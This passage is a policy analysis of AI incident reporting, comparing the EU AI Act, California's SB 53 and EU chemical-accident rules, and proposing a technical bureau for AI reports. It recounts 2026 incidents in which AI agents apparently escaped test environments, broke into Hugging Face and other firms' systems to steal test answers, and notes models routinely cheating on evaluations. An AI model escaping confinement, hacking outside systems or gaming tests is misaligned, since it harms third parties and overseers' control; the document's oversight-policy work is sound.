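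Deception is the only category in SB 53 that does not require harm, so it comes closest to an event-based trigger. It is much harder to apply than the 5% rule because the developer must establish that the model deceived it, that the test was not meant to provoke the deception, and that the episode shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of this can be known only after an investigation, although reports are meant to supply such information.

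### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Agents built on them left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being told to. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office.

OpenAI did not file a formal report about an earlier event at RubyGems, an online software registry. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May, and said the agents also tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the event and was in contact with the company, but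 had received no formal report.

Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the German wiki incident either, which conflicts with The Next Web's account. Either OpenAI filed the report after Euractiv's article or one of the outlets was mistaken.

Some lawyers and commentators read the AI Act narrowly, and on their reading none of these events was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face breach did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so Article 3(49) arguably does not cover it. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places the wiki event below the threshold too. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have reported more than the Act required.

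The broad reading relies on the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as reportable events. The code of practice for general-purpose models also supports this reading, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists reporting cyber incidents among their commitments.

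In the Hugging Face case, the broad reading seems safer for a company, even if a court might prefer the narrow one. Third parties' systems were compromised, and the code gives signatories a specific reason to report. The case for reporting is weaker for the wiki, and for RubyGems it depends partly on whether the agents tried to exploit a flaw. The spokesperson's statement, as Euractiv describes it, establishes only that no formal report on RubyGems had arrived. Soares goes further and writes that Brussels admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report. Euractiv calls the law "not entirely clear" on how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty rather narrowly.

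It is also disputed whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", but its statement does not mention reporting. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) finds support in the Act's definitions for the view that an unreleased model creates no duty to report. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU.

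California's answer was clearer. Officials there said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026. Arnold and Llerena had gone through the category of deception in July and found each part of it uncertain:

- The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and early public accounts did not show whether they had hidden their efforts.
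- OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment. It had not, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, designed it to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations probably did not apply.
- The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries. This makes it hard to argue that it demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

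The officials' conclusion is easiest to defend on the last point. But the category also seems a poor fit for what happened, because the main victim was an outside company and California's rule depends on whether the model deceived its own developer.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout had clearly met the threshold in the American state laws by the end of November.

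### An AI counterpart to the quantity released

The quantity criterion applies even when no one is hurt, because the substance is dangerous in itself. If more than a tonne of chlorine escapes from a tank, engineers elsewhere can learn from it even if the wind carried the gas away from people. The nearest counterpart for AI is probably a model acting outside the environment its developer confined it to. Regulators already treat confinement as a safety measure. According to Constantin, the AI Office asked in its first requests for information whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

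Such a trigger would clearly cover the breaches at Hugging Face and at the three companies that Gemini entered. It would also simplify the RubyGems case. OpenAI and the security researchers disagree about whether OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw, but both say the agents used an outside registry. If the agents were supposed to stay inside a test environment, the event would be reportable whichever side is right.

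Setting a minimum amount is harder. Without one, a company might have to report every stray request to a public web page. The minimum could be set in agent-hours, modelled on the directive's person-hours, so that 50 agents active outside for 12 hours would count as 600. But agent-hours are a much poorer guide to danger than the quantity of a chemical released. A larger release of chlorine is generally more dangerous than a smaller one, whereas one agent with the right password could do more damage in a minute than 50 agents could do by reading public pages for a week.

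It seems better to grade events by what the agents did. Reading a public page might not need a report, while entering a private system or altering someone else's data would always need one. The reporting threshold could also depend on the model, as the directive's thresholds depend on the substance. For a model with strong hacking abilities, any unauthorised contact with an outside system might be worth reporting.

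The directive sets the same chlorine limit for every plant in the EU, but AI developers usually decide for themselves where a test environment ends. A company could avoid reporting by giving its agents free internet access during tests, since nothing they did there would then count as "outside" the test environment. Regulators would therefore need to set minimum confinement standards for dangerous tests. In a related proposal, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should clarify which safety measures they can require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

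Someone must also notice an event before it can be reported. Outside researchers made the RubyGems incident public about four months after it happened, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those claims are right, a reporting rule triggered by escapes could produce fewer reports even as escapes became more common.

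A rule about escape would also miss ordinary products that do harm while working within their permissions, such as a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose. An AI law would still need harm-based thresholds like those Annex VI sets alongside its quantity criterion.

The directive's rule about effects in other countries might be easier to adapt. It sets no minimum level of damage. A similar rule for AI would have required a report on the Australian breach even if the portal contained nothing sensitive. It would have to be limited, for example to cases where an AI system enters or alters a foreign organisation's computers without permission, because popular AI services affect people in many countries every day. Such a rule would suit an international database well, because the affected country would have a clear interest in the report.

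Arnold and Llerena propose a wider approach, in which reporting depends on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. Loss of control or deception would be sufficient but not necessary for a report. This resembles the second part of Annex VI, under which national officials judge whether a chemical accident is of technical interest. The drawback is that under the existing AI laws the company would make that judgement, and it could say that it had expected the event.

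### Near misses and the cost of reporting them

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that people learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and public statements by AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, so Kara infers that those requirements have important gaps.

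In many of these incidents, agents did get into other people's systems. That makes these incidents closer to a chemical release without casualties than to a near miss in the usual sense. An AI law could use this distinction to require reports of such intrusions without also requiring a report each time a safeguard worked.

The order of events in 2026 supports GovAI's case for reporting less serious incidents, because near-miss reporting depends on such incidents coming before serious ones. OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki in the spring and used RubyGems in May, before the more serious Hugging Face breach in July. Huxiu, citing an investigation by safety experts, reports that OpenAI staff noticed abnormal communications during testing in May but let training continue. A report at that point could have prompted the AI Office to ask how the company confined its agents. It might not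 have prevented the breach, because OpenAI may not have understood what it was seeing and the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers.

The case for including internal use seems even stronger. Arnold and Llerena argue that AI developers will often be the first users of their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. A reporting duty that begins only at release leaves out a period when the developer may know far more about a model than any government does. The extra reports would also come from the few companies that develop such models, which have large staffs.

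Too many reports could still be a problem. An authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important one, and filling in forms takes engineers away from fixing the fault. With chemicals, there were too few near-miss reports, if anything. From 2019 to 2022, 27 member states produced 24 published records, or about six a year. This offers only limited reassurance, because those reports were optional and officials had to prepare each one.

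A compulsory rule for reporting AI near misses could produce too many reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. Developers can run very large numbers of automated tests, so if every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, one company could generate more reports in a week than eMARS has gathered in decades.

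The exception in SB 53 for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" offers part of a solution. A developer that tests whether a model will try to escape, and stops it, has run a successful test. Developers could report such attempts in a periodic summary with totals for each type of behaviour, but would have to file an individual report whenever a model got past a safeguard and reached something outside. Wei and Heim's uses for incident information include identifying new risks and estimating risks for insurance policies. A single detailed report can reveal a new risk, but insurers need totals to estimate how often something happens.

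Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Companies could file periodic reports on many events, and laws could let them combine and anonymise some of the information. If a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, the company could send a short notice first and the full report later. OpenAI's apology to Australia supports this last idea, since the company admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

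A reporting rule can discourage testing as well as investigation, because a company can have less to report if it does fewer or less thorough risk assessments. To prevent this, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum standard of assessment.

The "should" in Annex VI would probably be too weak for AI near misses, since the company would decide whether to report them. A short compulsory notice would give the authority most of that decision. Within a few days, the company would state that a model had got past a safeguard, what the model had reached and whether the event was over. The authority would then choose which events needed a full report.

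## Harms that are spread out, non-physical or hard to trace

A short notice works for an agent that breaks into a company's computers, because someone can say what happened, where and when. Many AI harms involve no such event. Three properties cause the difficulty, and each defeats a different part of accident reporting:

- **Spread-out harm** falls on many people in different places or at different times. An accident report starts from one place and one date, and this kind of harm has neither.
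- **Non-physical harm**, such as discrimination or a delusion, has no agreed unit. Without a unit, lawmakers cannot set a threshold like the hectares and euros in Annex VI.
- **Hard-to-trace harm** has no known source. A duty to report then achieves little, because nobody knows that the duty applies to them.

A harm can be spread out, non-physical or hard to trace without being all three. A wrongly refused loan is a non-physical harm, but it has a single victim and a known source. Malicious software that shuts down one hospital does its damage in one place, but investigators may never learn who or what wrote it.

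### A harm with no place or date

Employers in five EU countries use a hypothetical hiring tool to screen 500,000 applicants. Their old methods wrongly rejected 8% of applicants, or 40,000 people, while the tool wrongly rejects 10%, or 50,000. None of the 10,000 additional people wrongly rejected can see the pattern, because each gets the same email as every other unsuccessful candidate.

The employers cannot see it either. Suppose they used to reject 80% of applicants. An employer with 200 applicants would have rejected about 160 without the tool and rejects about 164 with it. Chance alone typically moves that number by about six in either direction, so four more rejections would not stand out. The increase is clear across all 500,000 applicants, where rejections rise from 400,000 to 410,000 and chance would typically move the total by fewer than 300.

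Even the total would not show that the extra rejections were mistakes, since the applicants might have been weaker that year. Employers find out how well the people they hired do the job, but rarely how the people they rejected would have done, and the company that sells the tool may know neither.

The AI Act has a category for spread-out harm, which it calls a widespread infringement. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, one form occurs when a single operator's breach of EU law harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. The provider must report it within two days to the authorities of the countries where it occurred. If the provider does not know where it occurred, the location is taken to be the business address of the deployer (the organisation using the system).

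So the Act can classify the hiring tool's errors and assign them to a place, at least if they break the law. But the two-day reporting period starts only when the provider becomes aware of the problem, and in this example nobody notices it.

### Harms without a unit

Read literally, the AI Act could make a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant reportable. The European Commission rejects this reading in its draft, on the grounds that authorities would receive many reports that need no action. The draft would limit reporting to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights.

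The Commission's draft does not define "large scale". For property, the Commission suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The right to equal treatment has no purchase price, so the Commission relies on examples, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

The number of people harmed does not determine whether an incident is reportable. The provider probably has a reportable infringement if most of the 10,000 people in the hiring example are women. If the errors are random, just as many people lose a chance at a job, but there may be no discrimination and so nothing to report.

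Other industries offer little experience to draw on. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems do not accept both safety incidents and rights incidents. They suggest this is partly because people, rather than technical systems, used to cause most rights violations.

Psychological harm is easier to measure when it is severe. The Commission's draft counts a "serious psychological disease" as serious harm to health if it impairs important activities, including day-to-day functioning, and a doctor can often judge whether it does. Milder harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, has no comparable test.

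### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states filed separately but share the same lawyers and large identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also allege a wide range of harms, and some of these are much easier to count than others:

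| Alleged harm | Possible unit | What the unit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Deaths | Whether the person would have died anyway |
| Delusions and paranoia | Diagnoses or hospital stays | People who never see a doctor |
| Poor tax advice | Money lost | Whether the user would have made the same mistake alone |
| Use of children's data without proper consent | Number of children | How much it matters to each child |
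| Weaker critical thinking | None agreed | Almost everything |

The claims in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) are unproven allegations. The state relies on personal knowledge only for OpenAI's public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the claims but does not know them first-hand.

OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The allegations may all date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states doubt that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of the new protections do not work as intended.

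Even if the states win, they might not establish that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Their main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, so a court could probably find the company deceptive without deciding whether ChatGPT caused a death. The cases could also end without a verdict, as happened in August when an $18 billion settlement ended a trial of Meta over teenagers' addiction to social media.

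An incident database that included these lawsuits would have to mark each harm as alleged, admitted or found by a court. It would also have to count each death only once, even if nine states cite it.

OpenAI's figures on users in distress do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* calls such conversations "extremely rare", which is true as a proportion, but with 800 million weekly users the percentages amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Many of these people would have been just as ill without ChatGPT,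 and it may have helped some of them.

### When nobody knows the source

OpenAI could disclose the Hugging Face break-in because it was running the agents itself. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, usually can't see what people do with it.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open weights stop developers from observing incidents. They find an experiment from June 2026 more concerning than the Hugging Face breach. In the experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The worm "adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next".

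Suppose a criminal released such a worm and it shut down a hospital. The hospital would know about the damage, but perhaps not that AI was involved. The criminal would know, but would have every reason to keep quiet. The model's provider would see nothing, so requiring it to report incidents would produce no report, even though the damage would be serious enough to pass almost any reporting threshold.

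Agents can create the same gap even when no criminal is involved. According to Matias and Zhang, people had access to hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could act, for example by browsing the web or controlling a computer. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight may never learn that it sent a thousand false complaints to a small firm.

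Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, not just the developer. This would help when a bank or hospital runs an open model, because the organization can keep its own logs. For high-risk systems, the AI Act already requires deployers to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

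Anonymous users will not report harm they cause, so the victim is often the only person who might. EU cybersecurity law already requires hospitals, power companies and similar organisations to report significant incidents. An AI incident database could also accept such reports, but only if its form let victims leave the name of the AI system blank.

### How sure a provider must be

Article 73 of the AI Act, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider does not have to prove that its system caused the harm. If someone has died, it must report even if it only suspects a link.

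The harm may also follow "directly or indirectly", so a human decision can come between the system's output and the harm. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers. The doctor's role in the decision does not exempt the provider from reporting.

Under the draft, a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. The Commission limits this to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm that results from a user's unexpected error does not count.

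This test works reasonably well for a single patient but badly for harm spread across many people. Suppose the hypothetical hiring tool repeats the 40,000 mistakes of the old methods and adds 10,000 more. Any given wrongly rejected applicant then has a 20% chance of being one of the extra 10,000. The provider could truthfully say of each one that the old methods would probably have rejected that person too, even though its tool has harmed 10,000 additional people.

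The test makes more sense when applied to the whole group, by asking whether fewer people would have suffered without the tool. The draft does not settle whether providers must apply it this way. Its credit-scoring example of an indirect cause concerns one person refused a loan, while its recruitment example concerns a group of candidates.

The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, but an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that knows a patient fell seriously ill, but not whether its software contributed, could therefore argue that the 15 days have not begun.

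The rule for deaths is better suited to hard-to-trace harm because suspicion alone creates the duty to report. Extending it to other serious injuries would produce more false alarms, but these would do less damage if the authority treated each report as a clue rather than an admission.

### Has chemical reporting already solved this?

A defender of the chemical model could argue that it has dealt with such harms for decades. The Seveso III Directive's definition of a major accident includes serious danger that is "immediate or delayed", and the dioxin released at Seveso in 1976 took time to become apparent. The Directive also uses person-hours to add up harms that are minor for each individual, such as being confined indoors for three hours. Some of these harms, such as a few hours without a telephone, rarely involve physical injury.

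This reply is convincing about delay and small harms. An AI law could count person-days in the same way, for instance when a faulty system stops people's welfare payments, because one day without a payment is much like another. But officials could not use this method to add up different kinds of harm, such as a lost job and a delusion.

However, the chemical examples all begin with an accident that someone noticed. At Seveso, a safety disk burst at a known factory on a known day. Person-hours add up the effects of one accident but don't combine those of a hundred small leaks at a hundred sites, which more closely resemble the hiring tool's harms.

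Regulators could reduce this difference by treating each version of an AI system as the event. A new version of a hiring tool or chatbot has a maker, a name and a release date, so officials could add up the harms from that version wherever they occurred. This would not help with agents whose users and models are unknown.

Authorities do not rely on accident reports for the most spread-out chemical harms. For pesticides, Wei and Heim describe an "enormous web" of reporting in the United States, which includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. If chemical regulators need this many sources to track harm from pesticides, AI regulators will probably need a similar range for chatbots.

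### Looking for patterns across many reports

Drug regulators face a similar problem. A patient who has a heart attack usually cannot tell whether a pill caused it, and often the doctor cannot either. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects and look for patterns, a system known as adverse event reporting. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system for AI. It is passive, meaning it depends on companies, professionals or the public to send in reports.

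Comparing many reports can reveal a possible harm even if no single report proves it. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about chatbot A, of which 40 mention delusions, and 10,000 reports about other chatbots, of which 100 do. The shares are 4% and 1%, and dividing the first by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. This ratio gives a regulator a reason to investigate, but it does not show how many users became ill, and one widely read news story about A could produce the same result.

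The method has had clear successes in medicine. Before the United States licensed a rotavirus vaccine in 1998, trials had found five cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 others, a difference that could have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national vaccine database had received 15 reports of the condition, and health officials suspended the vaccinations. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, and later studies confirmed the link.

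The condition was easier to trace because it was rare and distinctive, and tended to appear soon after a dose. Harms from chatbots are harder to trace because delusions and suicidal thoughts are common without chatbot use, and a company may change its model several times between a conversation and the report about it.

The existing data on AI are also much weaker. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts from people who said chatbots had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Many described delusional beliefs that the chatbot seemed to validate, and four described a suicide. The respondents volunteered and nobody verified their accounts, so the study describes its results as a preliminary signal, not evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it.

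Counts based on news reports can mislead even more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search of the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or general stories, such as a warning from a psychologists' association. Without these, the apparent tenfold increase was a rise from one individual case to three. Chatbot use was also growing, and the share of US adults who had used one for health information doubled to 32% between 2024 and December 2025.

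Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for severe, narrowly defined events and voluntary reports for milder harm. This would keep costs down, but there may be too few voluntary reports to reveal a pattern. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database.

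### Complaints and audits

People affected by a system can supply information that companies lack or keep to themselves. In one emergency department, according to Wei and Heim, staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families helped identify some.

Taken together, complaints can also reveal a pattern when no victim can trace the source. People whose identities are stolen rarely know which company lost their data. Yet a study that Wei and Heim cite found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general.

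A complaint channel at a regulator would miss most complaints unless other organisations passed theirs on. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that forwards reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea to the right agencies. With a similar service for AI, people would not have to work out whether to take their problem to the data protection authority or the consumer agency.

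Complaints would still not expose the hypothetical hiring tool, because its victims do not know they have anything to complain about. Exposing it requires an audit, in which someone independent tests the system or examines its decisions.

The best-known example is software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in a 2019 study in *Science*. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a substitute for medical need. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. No patient could have noticed the error. The researchers found it because they had both the software's scores and the medical records.

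An auditor of the hiring tool would need similar access to scores and qualifications, and to data on gender and ethnicity if the audit was testing for discrimination. Audits are also expensive. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while one investment in Anthropic was worth $4 billion.

Open-weight models are easier to audit in one respect, since anyone can download and test them. But testing shows only what a model can do, and the best available record of what anonymous users have done with it may be a victim's report that does not name a source.

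## A central technical bureau for accident reports

An audit in Spain or a complaint in Poland helps people elsewhere only if someone collects the findings, compares them and passes on the result. For chemical accidents, the Major Accident Hazards Bureau did this for more than twenty years. In January 2026 the European Environment Agency took over the accident database, but probably not the analysis.

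### The bureau's work

The bureau is at Ispra, in northern Italy. Duffield (2003), in *Major Accident Prevention Policy in the European Union*, describes its remit as "independent scientific and technical support" for the Commission. At the time, its staff:

- collected accident reports from member states in a consistent form, analysed them and sent the non-confidential results back;
- kept a register of hazardous sites, which listed 6,347 establishments by August 2002;
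- ran a library of guidelines, risk studies and accident histories that were hard to find elsewhere;
- supported working groups of national experts and industry representatives, which wrote non-binding guidance on the directive's technical requirements;
- organised seminars and conferences;
- did research, for example on detecting runaway chemical reactions early.

The report form was set by a Commission decision of December 2008, so the bureau could not redesign it on its own. Reports also seem to have been checked before publication, since *Understanding our chemical accident risks* (Wood, 2020), a presentation from the bureau, sorts them into stages such as "to confirm" and "published".

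Wood also lists work for inspectors, including common criteria for inspecting maintenance and staff training, a workshop, and a handbook on investigating accidents. Such work can improve accident reports, because an inspector who has learned to ask about training is more likely to record poor training as a cause.

The bureau's seminars sometimes led to proposals for new law. In 2000, explosions at a fireworks company in Enschede, the Netherlands, killed 22 people. According to Duffield, the bureau then held two seminars, which identified the classification of fireworks as the key issue. EU law sorted explosives by how easily they ignite, whereas United Nations transport rules distinguish explosives that can blow up all at once from those that mainly burn. The Commission proposed using the United Nations classes in the directive.

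Pooled reports had influenced the law even earlier. They showed that poor management was a root cause of most major accidents in the database, and the EU then added a requirement for safety management systems to Seveso II. Few national inspectorates could have found this pattern from their own accidents alone.

National authorities investigate accidents and punish companies, and neither Duffield nor Wood lists these among the bureau's tasks. This arrangement limits what the bureau can learn. Wood looked for the direct causes of 97 major accidents and 39 near misses that states had reported since 2016. Many reports listed corroded or worn equipment as the cause but gave no reason for its condition. Wood suggests that the authority may have left the reason out, the investigation may have missed it, or the fault may have been hard to diagnose. An analyst could not easily judge whether such cases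 needed further investigation, so Wood left that question to the operator and the inspector.

A central bureau can only pool findings that someone else has produced, and collecting more events does not remove this limit. The bureau also kept a database of chemical accidents reported in the news, much like the OECD's AI monitor. It recorded 1,091 events worldwide in 2020, including 321 in the EU and neighbouring countries in the European Economic Area. Such a database can show where accidents happen but seldom why, because journalists seldom have access to evidence such as maintenance records.

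### The move to the European Environment Agency

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1979* (2022) is the legal basis for the move and instructs the agency to set up and update two databases on the Commission's behalf, one for accidents and one for hazardous sites. The Commission wanted the records to be compatible with the agency's existing databases on industrial pollution. It hoped this would improve the information available to the public and make some risks easier to spot, such as an accident at one plant triggering another at a neighbouring plant.

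The European Environment Agency and the bureau started developing and testing the transfer in 2023. The bureau's system stopped accepting reports in the last quarter of 2025, and the data moved after that. According to the agency, each country must confirm that its old records have arrived intact before it can file new ones. A pause like this does little harm when states have a year to report. If an AI database required notices within days, its operators would need to keep the old system running until the new one worked.

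The Commission's decision transfers only the databases and does not mention the bureau, so the bureau presumably keeps its other work on accident analysis, guidance, working groups and training for inspectors.

The boundary between the agency's work and the bureau's is less clear for analysis. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, requires the accident database to contain an analysis of causes, the lessons learned and the measures needed to prevent a recurrence. The agency now has to keep that database up to date, but the decision does not specify who writes the analysis. The agency could do some of it, since its founding regulation allows it to collect and analyse data, but the bureau seems the better choice because it has specialists in chemical accidents.

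Hosting a database means storing the records, controlling access and keeping the reporting form working, while analysing it requires someone who understands the industry to compare the records. For example, a host can count the accidents at storage tanks. The bureau's analysts read the accounts of 21 such incidents and found 20 instances of problems with knowledge, such as poor training or missing documentation, and eight of poor maintenance.

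Different organisations can host the database and analyse the reports, provided that the analysts can see the full records and question the people who wrote them. For AI, hosting is easier to arrange than analysis. The OECD has already automated much of the collecting and sorting of news reports, but software cannot extract an incident's cause if nobody has established it.

### Is a body that cannot punish told more?

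A technical bureau plausibly receives franker reports than a regulator would, because the bureau cannot fine anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* similarly warns that sharing information about AI quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

The chemical system is weak evidence that a bureau without enforcement powers receives more candid reports. Companies report to a competent authority that has those powers, and they have already decided what to admit to it by the time a report reaches the bureau.

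Separating the bureau from enforcement might have made the national authority more candid, for example about an inspection that missed a fault. But the separation is incomplete even at the EU level. The bureau advises the department responsible for the directive and is part of the Commission, which can take a member state to court. An official who admits to poor inspections therefore cannot be certain that only scientists will read the admission.

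Some of the reports Wood quotes are quite blunt about companies. In one, a hose had not met the standards, and nobody in the company "(over a long period of time) had questioned the situation". In another, staff had come to accept deviations as normal and no longer trusted the temperature alarms. National authorities with enforcement powers filed these reports, so enforcement powers do not prevent critical findings, at least when officials can investigate for themselves. A better test of the bureau's influence would be to compare how often authorities criticise their own inspectors in reports to the bureau and in reports to a body that can punish them.

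If an AI company's own account is the main source of information about an accident, any protection has to apply when the company first reports. NASA's aviation reporting system does this by having pilots send their reports directly to a body that does not regulate them. If the AI Office read AI reports before a technical bureau received them, companies would still have the same reasons for caution.

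A company could send the regulator a short notice and the bureau a full technical account. The regulator could investigate the event but could not demand the account from the bureau. This rule would be hard to defend if someone died and the bureau knew the cause but the regulator did not, so it would need an exception for the worst cases. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to keep lower-severity incidents in voluntary channels and warns against sharing schemes that trigger a legal duty to report. However, its members would face the penalties, and its brief does not compare what companies disclose with and without protection.

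### Who could do this work for AI

Several existing bodies could do some of the bureau's work for AI:

| Body | Mandate | Members | Access to non-public reports | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major Accident Hazards Bureau, for comparison | Technical support for the Commission on chemical accidents | EU states must file; some other countries can | Full reports from national authorities | Its own accident analysts |
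| AI Office | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | An EU body | Yes, by law | Its own specialists, with advice from independent experts |
| OECD | Help governments compare and coordinate policy | 38 countries, not including China | No general right to them; its monitor uses the news | Analysts, but no laboratory for testing frontier models |
| International network of government AI institutes | Cooperate on the science of testing AI | Founded by nine countries and the EU | No power to require them | Testing teams in the member institutes |
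| Frontier Model Forum | Share safety information among companies and, later, with others | Six American companies or their subsidiaries | Yes, within narrow categories and only if members choose to share | Mainly the members' own safety and security teams |
| US-China channel | Warn the other government of serious incidents | Two governments | Only what the other side sends | Not announced |

The AI Office has the strongest right to information because it receives incident reports, but it is the least able to claim to be non-punishing because it can fine the companies that file them. It is more like a competent authority than the bureau. The Commission could copy the arrangement for chemical accidents and give the analysis to the Joint Research Centre. This would separate analysis from enforcement inside the EU, but governments elsewhere might still hesitate to send reports about their own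 companies to a part of the Commission.

That would be less of a problem for the OECD, which does not regulate AI companies. It also offers a common vocabulary, and its members can already report chemical accidents to eMARS voluntarily. To do more than collect news, it would need staff who could question confidential reports, and governments would have to send it those reports.

The network of AI institutes is stronger on this technical side. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU founded it in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests of AI models. An AI institute with access to the right model could rerun an incident in a controlled environment, perhaps many times, which a chemical analyst cannot do with a tank explosion. But the network has no authority over companies, and a member that receives confidential information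 from a developer may not be free to share it.

The Frontier Model Forum has the advantage that the relevant engineers already work for its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model;
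- "capabilities of concern", including hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own.

Members may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving defences. The Frontier Model Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year but does not describe them. The agreement would probably cover an agent that escaped from a test, but it would not cover a hiring tool that discriminates. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. The Forum wants to add companies and is considering how to share information with governments, so it might become a source for a public bureau. The companies would still decide what to send.

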